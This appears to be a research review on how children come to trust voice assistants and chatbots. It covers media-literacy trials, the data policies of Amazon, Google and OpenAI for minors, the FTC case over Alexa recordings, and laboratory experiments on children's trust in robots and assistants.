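A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it gives a better idea of the typical effect. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024) combined 49 experiments with 81,155 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Programmes of several sessions had stronger effects than single sessions. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) looked more narrowly at lessons on judging sources and found an average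 effect of 0.42 across 64 studies.

Fendt and colleagues found a smaller difference between long and short teaching. Courses of several sessions averaged 0.46 and one-off training averaged 0.38, with overlapping margins of error. Hours of teaching cannot fully explain how much pupils gain, since pupils in Bihar gained more from six hours than NewsWise pupils did from 15, although the two trials used different tests.

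Lessons improved how people searched for information by 0.51 standard deviations, but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. People can learn to search more widely and still draw the wrong conclusion from what they find. Of the four teaching methods, lateral reading had the largest average effect (0.55, from 14 studies).

Results vary widely around these averages. Fendt and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new, similar study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.33 and 1.17, so a school that adopts such a course cannot count on the average gain. Most of the studies took place in Western countries. Thirty-nine of the 64 were in schools, but only eight involved children, compared with 32 that involved adolescents and 24 that involved adults. The evidence is therefore thin for a nine-year-old who uses a voice assistant, and lessons about written sources may not apply to spoken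 answers.

### Doubting true claims as well

Advice about misinformation can make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. In 2022, researchers showed 6,127 adults in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong posts on a mock Facebook page, then asked them to rate two false claims and three true ones. Six groups saw different versions of a fact-check, media-literacy tips or news coverage about misinformation, and a seventh served as a comparison. In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false claims, but four reduced belief in the true ones. In Poland, two reduced belief in the false claims and four reduced belief in the true ones. No version had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

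Media-literacy tips on recognising biased news had the side effect of lowering belief in true claims in both the United States and Poland. The more common tips on spotting false stories did not significantly lower it in either country. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared.

Those participants spent minutes on the material, whereas a school course lasts for weeks. In Bihar, pupils who took the course were at first much more doubtful of false health claims, but also slightly more doubtful of true ones. Four months later, their belief in false claims was still 0.33 standard deviations below that of the comparison group. Their belief in true claims had mostly recovered and was only 0.06 lower, a difference that chance could easily produce.

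The true health claims were a weak test of whether the course made pupils more sceptical in general, because almost everyone already accepted that handwashing prevents infection and smoking causes cancer. A pupil could become much more sceptical and still believe both. The election stories were newer, so they were a harder test. Belief in the true ones differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the groups, with a margin of error from about −0.09 to +0.07, which rules out a large increase in general scepticism. Trust in reliable sources of health advice was 0.07 lower among pupils who had taken the course, which is a faint warning sign. Chance could still explain that difference, but less easily.

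Amar and colleagues regard a little extra doubt as acceptable in Bihar, where pupils began by believing nearly everything and mainstream Indian outlets sometimes broadcast falsehoods. The Italian pupils, by contrast, already doubted most posts. Those who had not yet seen a video correctly rejected false posts 77% of the time but accepted true ones only 32% of the time. The inoculation video made pupils more suspicious of both, so they judged false posts more accurately and true posts less accurately, and their overall accuracy barely changed. Inoculation need not have this effect, since the game Bad News rests on a similar idea and did not make Swedish students distrust credible news.

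If half the posts are true, a pupil who judges them as the Italian comparison group did will be right about 55% of the time. If eight in ten are true, she will be right 41% of the time, while a classmate who believes everything will be right 80% of the time. The researchers chose sources that the pupils did not know, which probably made the pupils warier than usual. Even so, a lesson that adds doubt would help a credulous class in Bihar but harm a suspicious one in Milan, so a teacher needs to know how trusting the pupils already are.

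The evidence that long courses do not cause lasting general scepticism comes mainly from Bihar, because neither the NewsWise trial nor the Bubble trial reported separate results for true stories.

### Checking a spoken answer

A child who reads a claim on a web page can examine the page's address, design, advertisements, author's name and date. Wineburg and colleagues list these features in their sample lesson and warn that they can mislead. But the features at least give the child a name to search for. A voice assistant may make the same claim in one sentence that includes no name except the assistant's.

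| What a child might check | On a web page | In a spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is making the claim | Usually a named site or author | Often only the assistant |
| How old the information is | Often a date | Usually nothing |
| What the claim rests on | Links or references, if the author gives any | Nothing to open, unless the assistant names a source |
| The exact wording | Stays on the screen | Gone once spoken, and a repeat may differ |
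| Whether others agree | A search for the claim | A search for the claim, if she has a screen |

A chatbot on a screen falls between the two columns. Its text stays visible, and some replies link to pages that a child can evaluate like any other unfamiliar source. She also has to check whether the page supports what the chatbot wrote.

Even when a pupil knows who is behind an assistant's answer, that knowledge helps her less than it would on the web. Websites differ, so looking them up helps her decide which to trust and which to avoid. Her assistant's answers all come from the same product. If she learns that it is usually right, she has good reason to rely on it in general, but she still has no way to tell which of its answers are right.

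To tell them apart, she has to check the claim against another source, as the second German group learned to do. She can also check a spoken answer this way if she has another device, can spell the words and remembers what she heard. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count, because the reply comes from the same source. A second assistant is only a partial check, since both may have been trained on the same web pages.

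A child will not check every answer, and an assistant would be of little use to her if she did. So she needs to know which answers are most likely to be wrong, and understanding how the system works might help. If she knows why a chatbot might make up a figure for how many bones a shark has, she has a reason to look up that answer and not check simple sums. The trials of source checking did not test this, because their pupils judged news stories, websites and posts.

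Lateral reading is better suited to judging whether to trust an assistant with data, because the judgement is about the company behind it. A pupil can look up what journalists, regulators and consumer groups have reported about the company's use of children's recordings, just as the students in Lincoln looked up a charity.

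## What assistants record and what children believe about it

Companies handle a child's words differently depending on the product, the child's age, the parents' settings and the year. Most of the facts come from the companies' own notices, which are promises that a company may not keep. In 2023, the US government accused Amazon of breaking its promises about Alexa.

### What Amazon keeps

According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, a recording on an Echo, the speaker that runs Alexa, normally begins a fraction of a second before the wake word and ends when the software classifies the exchange as over. A blue light shows that the device is recording. The account holder can review the recording and its transcript.

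A child could learn that an assistant records only after someone says its name. This is nearly right, but Follow Up Mode lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word, and Amazon turns it on when a household joins Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa. Teaching children to watch the lights may be safer. On an Echo, a red light means someone has pressed the button that cuts power to the microphones.

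The account holder can have Amazon delete recordings and transcripts automatically after 3 or 18 months, or choose not to save recordings. Even if recordings aren't saved, Amazon keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last request in that conversation. A child whose parent has turned off recordings may not realise that Amazon still keeps the text of what they said.

Deleting a voice recording also removes less than a child might expect. Amazon may keep records of how Alexa responded to a request, such as the products it searched for. Developers of skills, which are third-party apps for Alexa, may keep the data they collected, although they do not receive voice recordings. Amazon may also keep using a model it has already trained on a recording. People review what Amazon calls "an extremely small sample" of interactions, for example to correct software that transcribed "Austin" as "Boston".

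Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure*, last updated in April 2026, adds rules for children under 13. Amazon needs a parent's permission to collect a child's personal information, which can include the child's name, voice, photos and location. It uses this information to provide and improve its products, and sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps it. Without permission, Amazon may still process a child's voice to run some children's features, but it does not store the recording. It also promises not to show interest-based advertisements to a child who is using a child profile, but that promise may not cover a child who is using a parent's profile.

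Parents can also monitor particular voice interactions their children have with Alexa. Amazon directs them to the Alexa app or the privacy settings to do this, so they may learn what a child has told the speaker in confidence.

These practices can change quickly. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reports that some Echo owners could keep their voice recordings off Amazon's computers by having the device process their requests itself. Amazon withdrew that setting on 28 March 2025 as it expanded Alexa's use of generative AI. A 2024 worksheet that recommended the setting would have been out of date a year later.

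### The case over children's recordings

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an American law, requires online services for children under 13 to tell parents what data they collect, get parents' consent and delete the data if parents ask. The services may not keep the data longer than is reasonably necessary.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked Amazon to delete them. The agency said that even when parents did ask, Amazon left transcripts in some of its databases. It also alleged that Amazon used data it had kept unlawfully to improve Alexa. Children's speech patterns and accents differ from those of adults, so the recordings were useful for training the software to understand children.

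Amazon settled under a final order that requires it to delete any child profile that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. Amazon must also delete a child's information at a parent's request and may not misrepresent its practices. The FTC's summary of the proposed order also lists a ban on using voice data to create or improve products after a customer has asked Amazon to delete that data.

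A settlement does not prove the allegations. Amazon replied that it had discussed its approach to COPPA with the FTC before launching its children's service, that it required parents' consent, and that parents could decide whether it kept recordings and for how long.

If the allegations were right, a mother who read Amazon's assurances carefully, deleted her son's recordings and told him that his words were gone would have been wrong. Her son would still have received credit for that answer on a quiz based on the company's notices. Lessons about data can therefore teach children what a company has promised, but they also need to explain that regulators sometimes find that companies have broken their promises.

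### Google's and OpenAI's rules for minors

Google has two assistants that a child might use, and their rules differ. The older one, Google Assistant, answers spoken requests on phones, speakers and displays. Google's notice on children's audio, last modified in May 2022, says that saving voice recordings is off by default and that the assistant works without it. When the setting is off, Google normally processes the audio to answer the request and then deletes it immediately. When it is on, Google may store the recording, along with a few seconds of audio from before the request, and use it to improve its speech recognition. If a parent has agreed to Voice Match, which identifies who is speaking, the device may also save audio from a small number of the child's requests and temporarily send it to Google.

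The newer one, Gemini, is a chatbot. Google explains in a help page for parents that a parent must turn it on before a child under 13 can use it with a supervised account. Google does not offer it to these accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Children under 13 cannot use Keep Activity, the setting that saves chats.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, revised in October 2026, explains what the Keep Activity setting does for users in general. When it is on, Google saves chats for 18 months by default and uses them to train its models. When it is off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them. If the 72-hour rule applies to under-13s, as seems likely, Google normally keeps a ten-year-old's chat for only three days.

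Few children would guess that reporting a wrong answer may cause Google to keep their chats for years instead of days. When a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback about an answer, Google also collects up to 24 hours of that person's chats. Staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. The help page for parents encourages children to mark bad responses.

OpenAI does not intend ChatGPT for children under 13, and users under 18 need a parent's permission, according to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026. Parents and teenagers can choose to link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, by default a linked teenager can use voice and OpenAI can use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. Memory, which lets ChatGPT use saved details to personalise its replies, is also on by default in most places. A parent can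 turn off all three settings, but the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, in which case OpenAI tells the parent.

A lesson can be hard to keep accurate. For example, an earlier version of the same help page, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed the training default as off. OpenAI does not explain the difference in either version, so it may have changed the setting or corrected an error.

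Parents cannot read the conversations of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs, but trained reviewers at OpenAI assess signs of serious self-harm or disordered eating in them before the company alerts a parent. A 14-year-old who learns only that her parents can't see her chats could wrongly conclude that nobody can.

OpenAI keeps a conversation until the user deletes it and then removes it within 30 days. It makes exceptions for safety, security and legal reasons, and for data it has already separated from the account if the user allowed training. It keeps the audio of dictated messages as long as the chat, according to OpenAI's *Voice Dictation*.

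| Assistant and user | How long the company keeps the child's words | Training by default | What a parent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, under 13, with a parent's consent | No fixed limit | Amazon may use them to improve its products | Review and delete individual requests |
| Google Assistant, child's account | Usually only long enough to answer | No | Turn saving on, then review or delete recordings |
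| Gemini, under 13 | Probably 72 hours, or up to three years after feedback | Probably not, except after feedback | Turn access on or off |
| ChatGPT, linked teenager | Until deletion, plus up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes | Change settings, but not read chats |

A teacher who tells a class that "AI keeps everything you say" will be roughly right about some of the assistants the pupils use and wrong about others.

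### How often the answers are right

None of these notices gives an error rate. Google warns that Gemini can present inaccurate information as fact, and OpenAI tells users not to rely on the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Both warnings would apply equally to a system that got four in ten answers wrong and one that got one in a thousand wrong. A child who reads them has a reason to check important answers but cannot work out from them how much to trust the rest.

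Children's accounts give a rough idea of how older voice systems performed at home. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, interviewed 28 Scottish primary-school children in 2022. Most found that their smart speakers answered quickly and usually correctly. Others described speakers that played the wrong song, misheard a title or seemed to understand parents better than children. Children notice such failures at once, but they may never notice a factual error, such as a wrong date for a battle, so their impressions cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

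Assistants have improved quickly since then. Amazon and Google have been bringing language models into their voice products, and the models have become much more accurate. A lesson that accurately described a smart speaker in 2022 may underrate its replacement.

A pupil who has learned that her assistant is "often wrong" may reject a quarter of its answers at random. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, her share of correct decisions will be five percentage points lower than if she had accepted every answer. If the next version is right 95% of the time and she keeps doing this, her share will be 22.5 points lower.

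It would be better to teach pupils which questions are risky, such as those with a false premise or about obscure facts. This advice also needs updating, since an assistant that gains web search may become much more reliable on recent news. Pupils could also test the current version with questions whose answers they can check. They would need many questions, because one error in 20 answers is consistent with a true error rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

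### What Scottish children believed about Alexa

Besides the interviews, Andries and Robertson collected questionnaires from 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two schools in central Scotland. Most of the children (92%) had a smart speaker at home, usually one with Alexa. The table shows some of their answers.

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Alexa smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Does it always give correct information? | 35% | 44% | 21% |
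| Can your smart speaker think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Would you be upset if strangers could hear everything you said to it? | 71% | 12% | 17% |
| Would you be upset if people at home could? | 34% | 22% | 44% |

Andries and Robertson conclude that most of the children overestimated the assistant's abilities, but the children's answers about whether it gives correct information support a milder conclusion. About a third were clearly too trusting. The rest said "no" or "maybe", which the researchers call appropriately sceptical.

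The question about being smart is harder to interpret, because it has no agreed right answer. Many of the interviewed children used "smart" to mean having quick access to many facts. One boy was impressed that Alexa could say in about a second how many people play the video game Fortnite, which he thought would take scientists ten minutes. The 11-year-olds were more likely than younger children to call Alexa smart, even though they realised that its information was not always correct. A child can therefore think an assistant is smart without believing everything it says, so a survey that asks only about intelligence does not measure children's trust in its answers.

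Their ideas about how it works varied widely. One child thought that people at computers listened for the wake word and typed the replies. Another thought that someone had recorded every possible answer in advance. When a girl suggested that programmers had entered an answer to every question, her classmate objected that they would have needed to know the future to include the weather. One of the oldest boys came close to the truth when he described microphones that wait for the name, a large store of example voices that helps the system cope with accents, and a database in which it finds the kitchen lights.

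Some of the older children explained Alexa by recalling a class in which they had written exact instructions for making a jam sandwich. Such lessons explain ordinary programs well, but language models and speech recognition learn patterns from examples instead of following a written instruction for each case. Andries and Robertson recommend teaching the basics of machine learning alongside algorithms. They also cite research suggesting that children may not fully understand the internet until they are 13 or older, which would make it harder to explain to them where a recording goes.

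### Cautious for the wrong reasons

These children mostly thought about privacy in terms of other people. In the interviews, many worried that a brother would tease them about their songs or that a burglar would learn their address. None showed awareness that the skills they used might pass on information about their family, and only one mentioned third-party companies. Such sharing is a realistic concern. Andries and Robertson cite a 2021 study which found that 23% of 1,146 skills that asked for personal data had a missing, incomplete or misleading privacy policy.

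A few children did think about the company. One wrote on the questionnaire that Alexa reports what it hears to the company "it works for". A boy in the last year of primary school predicted that Alexa would respond with advertisements for "anti-crying material" if he told it he was sad.

Most children (82%) said they did not tell their smart speaker secrets, but some of those who explained why misunderstood the risk. Two boys feared that a secret would travel through Amazon's network to other people's Alexas, which might then repeat it to anyone who asked. Another group imagined Alexa and Apple's assistant Siri working together to spread secrets. A girl who did trust Alexa with secrets reasoned that "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not", and a boy said he talked to it after a really bad day because he didn't want to talk to a human.

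None of these children understood well what Amazon stores, but their mistakes led them to behave in opposite ways. If a teacher explained only that one family's speaker does not pass on what it hears to another's, the two boys would understand the system better but might start telling their speaker secrets. They would also need to know that Amazon may keep the recording and that their parents may be able to play it back.

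Accurate information may change what children say to an assistant. Most of the children interviewed said that if strangers or relatives could hear them, they would use the speaker much less or keep to practical requests. However, they made these predictions in front of classmates, and some were theatrical, such as one boy's claim that he would probably throw Alexa out of the window.

The study has other limits. Both schools were in relatively well-off areas, and the researchers did not observe the children using their speakers. Even if the 166 children had been a random sample, the finding that 35% thought Alexa was always correct would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Among the youngest children, the figure was 40%, but there were only 55 of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

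The children were also describing a device they used mainly for music. Playing music made up 40% of the activities they selected, and asking questions only 20%. These percentages may not apply to a chatbot that explains homework and remembers earlier conversations, because it gives children more occasions to rely on its answers and reveal things about themselves.

### Do children who know more trust less?

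Older children usually know more about technology, so comparing age groups gives a first clue about whether knowledge affects trust. Overall, 62% of the children trusted their smart speaker less than a friend, 28% trusted it equally and 9% trusted it more. Among the eight-year-olds, 49% trusted it equally and 13% trusted it more. The eight- and nine-year-olds were also more likely than older children to tell it secrets.

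But the oldest children were less likely than younger ones to be upset at the idea of strangers or people at home hearing what they said. They may have had less to hide because they used the speaker less often, or they may have cared less. Trust in the device and concern about who was listening both fell with age.

Knowing more about who runs an assistant can even raise trust. The one child who mentioned third-party companies thought a Google speaker would be good to trust as long as Google itself had made it. His answer shows only that knowledge doesn't always lower trust. Andries and Robertson did not score each child's knowledge and compare it with that child's trust, which researchers would have to do to find out whether knowledge usually lowers trust.

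Even a clear correlation between knowledge and trust would not show that teaching works, because age alone could produce it. The table gives an invented example with 100 children aged 8 and 100 aged 11. Within each age group, children who know how an assistant stores data trust it just as often as those who do not.

| Age | Trust among children who know | Trust among children who do not |
|---|---|---|
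| 8 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| 11 | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Both | 36 of 100 (36%) | 54 of 100 (54%) |

Older children both know more about data storage and trust assistants less. This alone explains why, when all ages are pooled, trust appears 18 percentage points lower among children who know more. Teaching the eight-year-olds how data storage works would not change their trust.

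A researcher can adjust for age, but other explanations for a link between knowledge and distrust are harder to rule out. A child who already distrusts the speaker may ask more questions about it, so that distrust leads to knowledge. A parent who works with computers may explain how the device works and forbid the children to tell it anything private. A child whose accent the software handles badly may learn about speech recognition because of the repeated errors. Following the same children for several months would help show whether knowledge or distrust came first, but a parent's influence could still explain both.

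Randomised trials of privacy lessons avoid these problems, but researchers still need to compare any fall in trust with how the company collects and uses data. Becoming more reluctant to share information might be appropriate for a 15-year-old whose linked ChatGPT account allows training on their chats by default, but unnecessary for an eight-year-old who asks Google Assistant about the weather with recording switched off.

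## Laboratory experiments on when children believe a machine

In laboratory experiments, researchers choose at random which children see a machine make mistakes or hear about its limits. They mostly study children aged 3 to 10, who are younger than most pupils in the school trials on news. The machines are often robots that follow a script.

### Two informants and an unfamiliar object

Many of these experiments use some form of the selective-trust method. A child meets two informants, who name objects she already knows. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. The experimenter then shows her an object she has never seen and has her choose which informant to ask about it. Alternatively, both informants name the object, one saying "dax" and the other "wug", and the child decides which one is right. She has no other way of knowing the name, so her choice shows which informant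 she trusts more.

According to a meta-analysis cited in *Honest machines?* (Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, 2024), children aged 4 to 6 consistently give more weight to an informant's accuracy than to its social characteristics. Younger children do so less consistently.

Because the method forces a choice, a child who distrusts both informants may look the same as one who trusts the better one completely. Li and Yow (2024) avoided this by showing each child only one informant. They had 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 watch either a woman or Nao, a small humanoid robot, name familiar objects. Some informants got the names right and others got them wrong. The same informant then named unfamiliar objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted the new names. The woman matched her movements to the robot's to keep the comparison fair, according to Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust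 in Robots vs Humans*.

Children trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. After mistakes, children younger than about four and a half trusted the robot less than the woman, while older children treated the two alike. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found a similar pattern in a study that included a voice assistant. The 180 Chinese preschoolers, about four years old on average, trusted assistants and robots according to their past accuracy, but kept trusting people who had been wrong.

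Many four-year-olds can therefore adjust their trust in a machine to how accurate it has been, without any lesson on how it works. But these mistakes were easy for them to see because they already knew the right names.

### What children expect of an assistant

At home, children often have to decide whether to believe an assistant before they know how accurate it has been. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2022) tested whether children's trust depends on the type of question. They ran two studies, each with 40 children aged 4 to 5 and 40 aged 7 to 8, using a human informant and a voice assistant that was new to the children.

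In one study, children heard an assistant and a human answer questions and indicated whom they believed. The human was introduced as the experimenter's friend. Compared with younger children, older children trusted the assistant more for facts and the human more for personal information about the experimenter. Whether children believed a statement also predicted whether they remembered it later, so misplaced trust may have lasting effects. In the other study, children chose whom to ask, and the same age differences appeared.

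This division is sensible because a machine is more likely to have information about how far away the moon is than about what a stranger likes for breakfast. But children's choices of whom to ask were not related to what they thought each informant could know, or to whether they had a voice assistant at home. This casts some doubt on the assumption behind mechanism teaching that a better idea of what information a system can have will change how a child uses it. With only 80 children, however, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

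Children may also apply lower standards to an assistant than to a person. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 American children aged 4 to 6 to choose between a voice assistant (Alexa, Siri or Google) and a human informant. The human was another child for 143 of them and a teacher for the other 167. One informant always gave real explanations, for example that a light comes on because a completed circuit lets electricity flow. The other gave circular ones, for example that the light comes on because the switch is on.

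Most children preferred to ask the assistant, and most preferred its explanations. They tended to rate even its circular explanations as good, but were no more likely to call the teacher's circular explanations good than not good.

The quality of the explanations still made some difference, as children no longer judged the assistant to be better at science when the teacher gave the real explanations. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because each child chose the brand of assistant she knew best, while the teacher was only a picture. The study does not measure over-reliance, because a circular explanation is empty rather than false. It does suggest that a child who would notice an assistant calling a ball a shoe may not notice when a fluent answer explains nothing.

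Fewer experiments have used chatbots. Murugavel and Girouard, in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. Children preferred a doctor to a chatbot 98% of the time, but an ordinary grown-up to a chatbot only 60% of the time. The children heard no answers, so their choices reflect what they expected of chatbots rather than how well they could judge one. Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025), in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, described a more direct test that had not yet begun. They planned to show 216 children answers from people and chatbots, and to examine how the children judged invented facts, faulty logic and typing errors.

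### Checking more after seeing errors

A child who has noticed errors could check the next claim instead of rejecting it, which would protect her from false claims without making her dismiss true ones. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, measured how much children checked.

In one experiment, 60 children aged 4 to 6 saw an e-book with 12 statements about animals, each next to an accurate picture. For half the children, all 12 statements were true. For the others, four were plainly false, such as a claim that zebras have red and green stripes. The next chapter introduced 20 aliens called zorpies, all wearing dark glasses, and stated that every zorpie had exactly three eyes. Children could remove the glasses from as many zorpies as they liked before deciding whether this was true.

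Children who had encountered false statements checked 6.63 zorpies on average, compared with 2.17 for the others. A few children who checked nearly all 20 raised the first average, and by a measure less sensitive to them, the difference was only one or two zorpies. A little extra checking can still matter. If two of the 20 zorpies had broken the rule, a child who checked two would have had a 19% chance of finding one, compared with 59% for a child who checked seven.

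Seeing errors had made the children more careful, but 57 of the 60 still accepted the claim about zorpies, which was true. A lesson on assistants should aim for the same result.

In a second experiment with 62 children aged 4 to 7, the share of false animal statements ranged from none to 80%. Each statement appeared as a separate search result with its own voice. The more false statements children heard, the more zorpies they checked, so they seemed to respond to the reliability of the results as a whole and not just to one speaker. Four children, all of whom had heard mostly false statements, wrongly rejected the true claim. With only 12 or 13 children per group, the exact relationship between errors and checking is uncertain.

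These results suggest an alternative to teaching children how a machine works. The children were not told who wrote the e-book, how the search engine chose its results, or why either might be wrong. They noticed errors about animals and then became more careful about believing claims about aliens. If children respond to assistants the same way, a teacher could let pupils catch an assistant making mistakes instead of teaching them how language models work.

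Children can also respond quickly when a source becomes less reliable. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged 4 to 7 play a word game with a robot or a human partner on video. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for a strange object, the child chose a name, and the game revealed the right one. The partner's first four suggestions were right and the last four were wrong.

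About 61% of children followed the partner's first suggestion, before they had any evidence about it. After one error, 57% to 68% still followed its suggestion, depending on the partner and how it reacted to its mistake. After two errors, at most 43% did in any group, and most groups were close to the one-third expected from random guessing.

Abandoning the partner was the right choice in this game because it never recovered. An assistant's errors are usually more scattered. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of giving two wrong answers in a row somewhere in 100 questions. A child who stopped believing it after those two errors would reject many right answers.

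Older children also trusted a robot for longer when it apologised for its mistakes, even though its next suggestion was just as wrong. Chatbots often apologise when a user corrects them, so a child may forgive an error that should have made her more careful.

### Errors that children do not notice

Children can learn from an assistant's errors only if they notice them. Orticio and colleagues made the errors in their study as obvious as possible by putting an accurate picture beside every false statement. They expect that errors a child cannot detect would probably not affect later checking. Many chatbot errors are hard for children to detect because nothing beside the answer contradicts it. If a chatbot tells a nine-year-old the wrong number of bones in a shark, for example, there is no picture to show that sharks have none.

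Unnoticed errors can also mislead a child about how reliable an assistant is. The error rate she sees is the actual error rate multiplied by the share of errors she notices. If an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and she notices one error in five, it will seem to her to be wrong only 2% of the time. If a new version gets 5% wrong, but its errors are so plausible that she notices none, it will seem perfect and she will see no reason to check its answers.

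A child is most likely to notice an assistant's errors about things she already knows, where she needs its help least. Teaching her how the assistant works might help with the errors she would miss, because it could show her which answers to check even when nothing about them looks wrong. Seeing the assistant make errors could teach her how much to check. None of these experiments compared teaching children how an assistant works with showing them its errors.

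A teacher can also reveal hidden errors by showing pupils a chatbot's answer beside evidence that contradicts it. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* (2025) argues that children can learn from such mistakes. But pupils who have been shown errors in class may still miss the next one at home. Orticio and colleagues suggest that lessons should concentrate on where to find evidence and how to judge it, because doubting an answer only helps children who know how to check it.

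People do not always become cautious after noticing a machine fail. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which all the adults followed a robot guide during what they thought was a fire, although half of them had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

### Telling children what a robot lacks

An adult or the machine itself can tell children about its limits before they see it fail. In *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged 8 to 10 interacted with a robot. The robot told some of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. These children trusted it less and felt less close to it than the others did. The explanation made them see the robot as less human, which statistically accounted for part or all of both effects.

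Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, had an experimenter, rather than the robot, explain the robot's limits. They thought children would find her more credible, and that a robot describing its own limits might seem self-aware. For about 12 minutes, Nao played a guessing game, told a story and danced with each of 144 children aged 8 to 9. The experimenter interrupted 14 times to comment. Half the children heard about what robots lack, such as feelings and a sense of self. The other half heard an equally long commentary on other subjects, such as the creatures in fairy tales.

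On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.89 among children who had heard about the robot's limits and 4.33 among the others. Closeness averaged 3.75 and 3.89 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust varied much more among the children who had heard about the limits (standard deviation 0.94, compared with 0.53). The explanation may have greatly reduced some children's trust and hardly changed that of others, which the averages don't show.

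In a third experiment, van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some children see that a person was operating the robot remotely.

| What children learned | How they learned it | Children | Trust | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is a machine and lacks human psychological capacities | The robot told them | 276, aged 8–10 | Lower | Lower |
| The robot lacks human psychological capacities | An experimenter told them | 144, aged 8–9 | Lower | No significant change |
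| A person operates the robot | They saw the operation | 168, aged 7–10 | No significant change | No significant change |

The last experiment comes closest to teaching children how a machine works, because it showed them what produced the robot's behaviour. They then saw the robot as less autonomous and less human, but trusted it as much as before. So children can understand a machine better without trusting it any more or less.

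Where trust did fall, it is hard to tell whether it became more accurate. The 2020 questionnaire asked about benevolence and honesty, but a scripted robot has no intentions that could be kind or deceitful. A lower score might therefore be more realistic, but nobody can say what the right score is, or whether a robot should be scored on these traits at all. The children also had no right and wrong answers to judge, so the researchers could not calculate over-reliance or under-reliance. Ozturk and colleagues could compare trust with a standard because they used a rubric to score the chatbots that pupils designed. They found that middle-school pupils' trust exceeded the quality of their chatbots' design, while high-school pupils' trust matched it more closely.

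Believing that a robot has good intentions is closer to trusting it with data than to trusting its answers, but the questionnaire did not measure what children were willing to tell the robot. Van Straten, quoted in the University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021), found that children may regard robots as potential friends even when they know the robots' technological limits. If so, understanding the machine correctly may not stop a lonely child from confiding in it.

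The explanations covered intelligence, emotions and several other capacities together, but these may affect different kinds of trust. In *The Minds That Matter*, children thought a robot with a "mind" was intelligent and wanted to learn from it, while they thought a robot with a "heart" was benevolent. Telling children only that a chatbot has no feelings might therefore make it seem less kind without making them doubt the facts it gives.

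The experimenter told children that robots can only say what is in their computer. This fairly described Nao's prepared story, but a child who applied it to a chatbot might conclude that a person had written and checked every answer.

### A game in which every suggestion was partly wrong

In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) put children aged 8 to 10 in a situation closer to using a chatbot for homework. In a biology game, each child read a card with relevant facts and made a first judgement. An AI agent then offered a suggestion that was incomplete or partly wrong. The child could accept it, question it or look for more evidence among the clues on the screen.

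The researchers recruited 12 children and obtained 11 usable sessions. Only one child accepted the suggestion. Five questioned it, three looked for evidence and two did not make a choice. Of the five who questioned it, three identified the mistaken concept, one pointed to evidence in the game and one disagreed without giving clear evidence.

These children look much less trusting than those who accepted circular explanations from Alexa, but several features of the game encouraged doubt:

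- Children had read the facts and committed themselves to a judgement before they saw the suggestion, so they could notice a conflict.
- The clues were on the same screen, so checking took little effort.
- Two of the three options expressed doubt, and the game offered them at the moment of decision. A chatbot rarely asks a child whether she would like to question its answer.

Having three options to choose from could by itself have produced much of the result. If the nine children who made a choice had picked an option at random, about three would have accepted the suggestion, and there is a 14% chance that no more than one would have.

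The game also could not measure under-reliance, because every suggestion was partly wrong. After the game, children rated their awareness that the AI could make mistakes highly (4.83 on average) and their trust in it moderately (3.33), but they had just helped correct one of its mistakes.

Liu and colleagues also varied the agent's style. All four children who played with a friendly, partner-like agent questioned its suggestion, while those who played with a more impersonal agent were more inclined to look for evidence. They treat these differences as preliminary because each version had only a few players.

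The game does show that some children of this age can find and explain an error in an AI's suggestion when they are given the relevant facts. A follow-up could mix in correct suggestions, then remove the clues and prompts to see how much children check on their own.

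## Workshops in which children learn how assistants work

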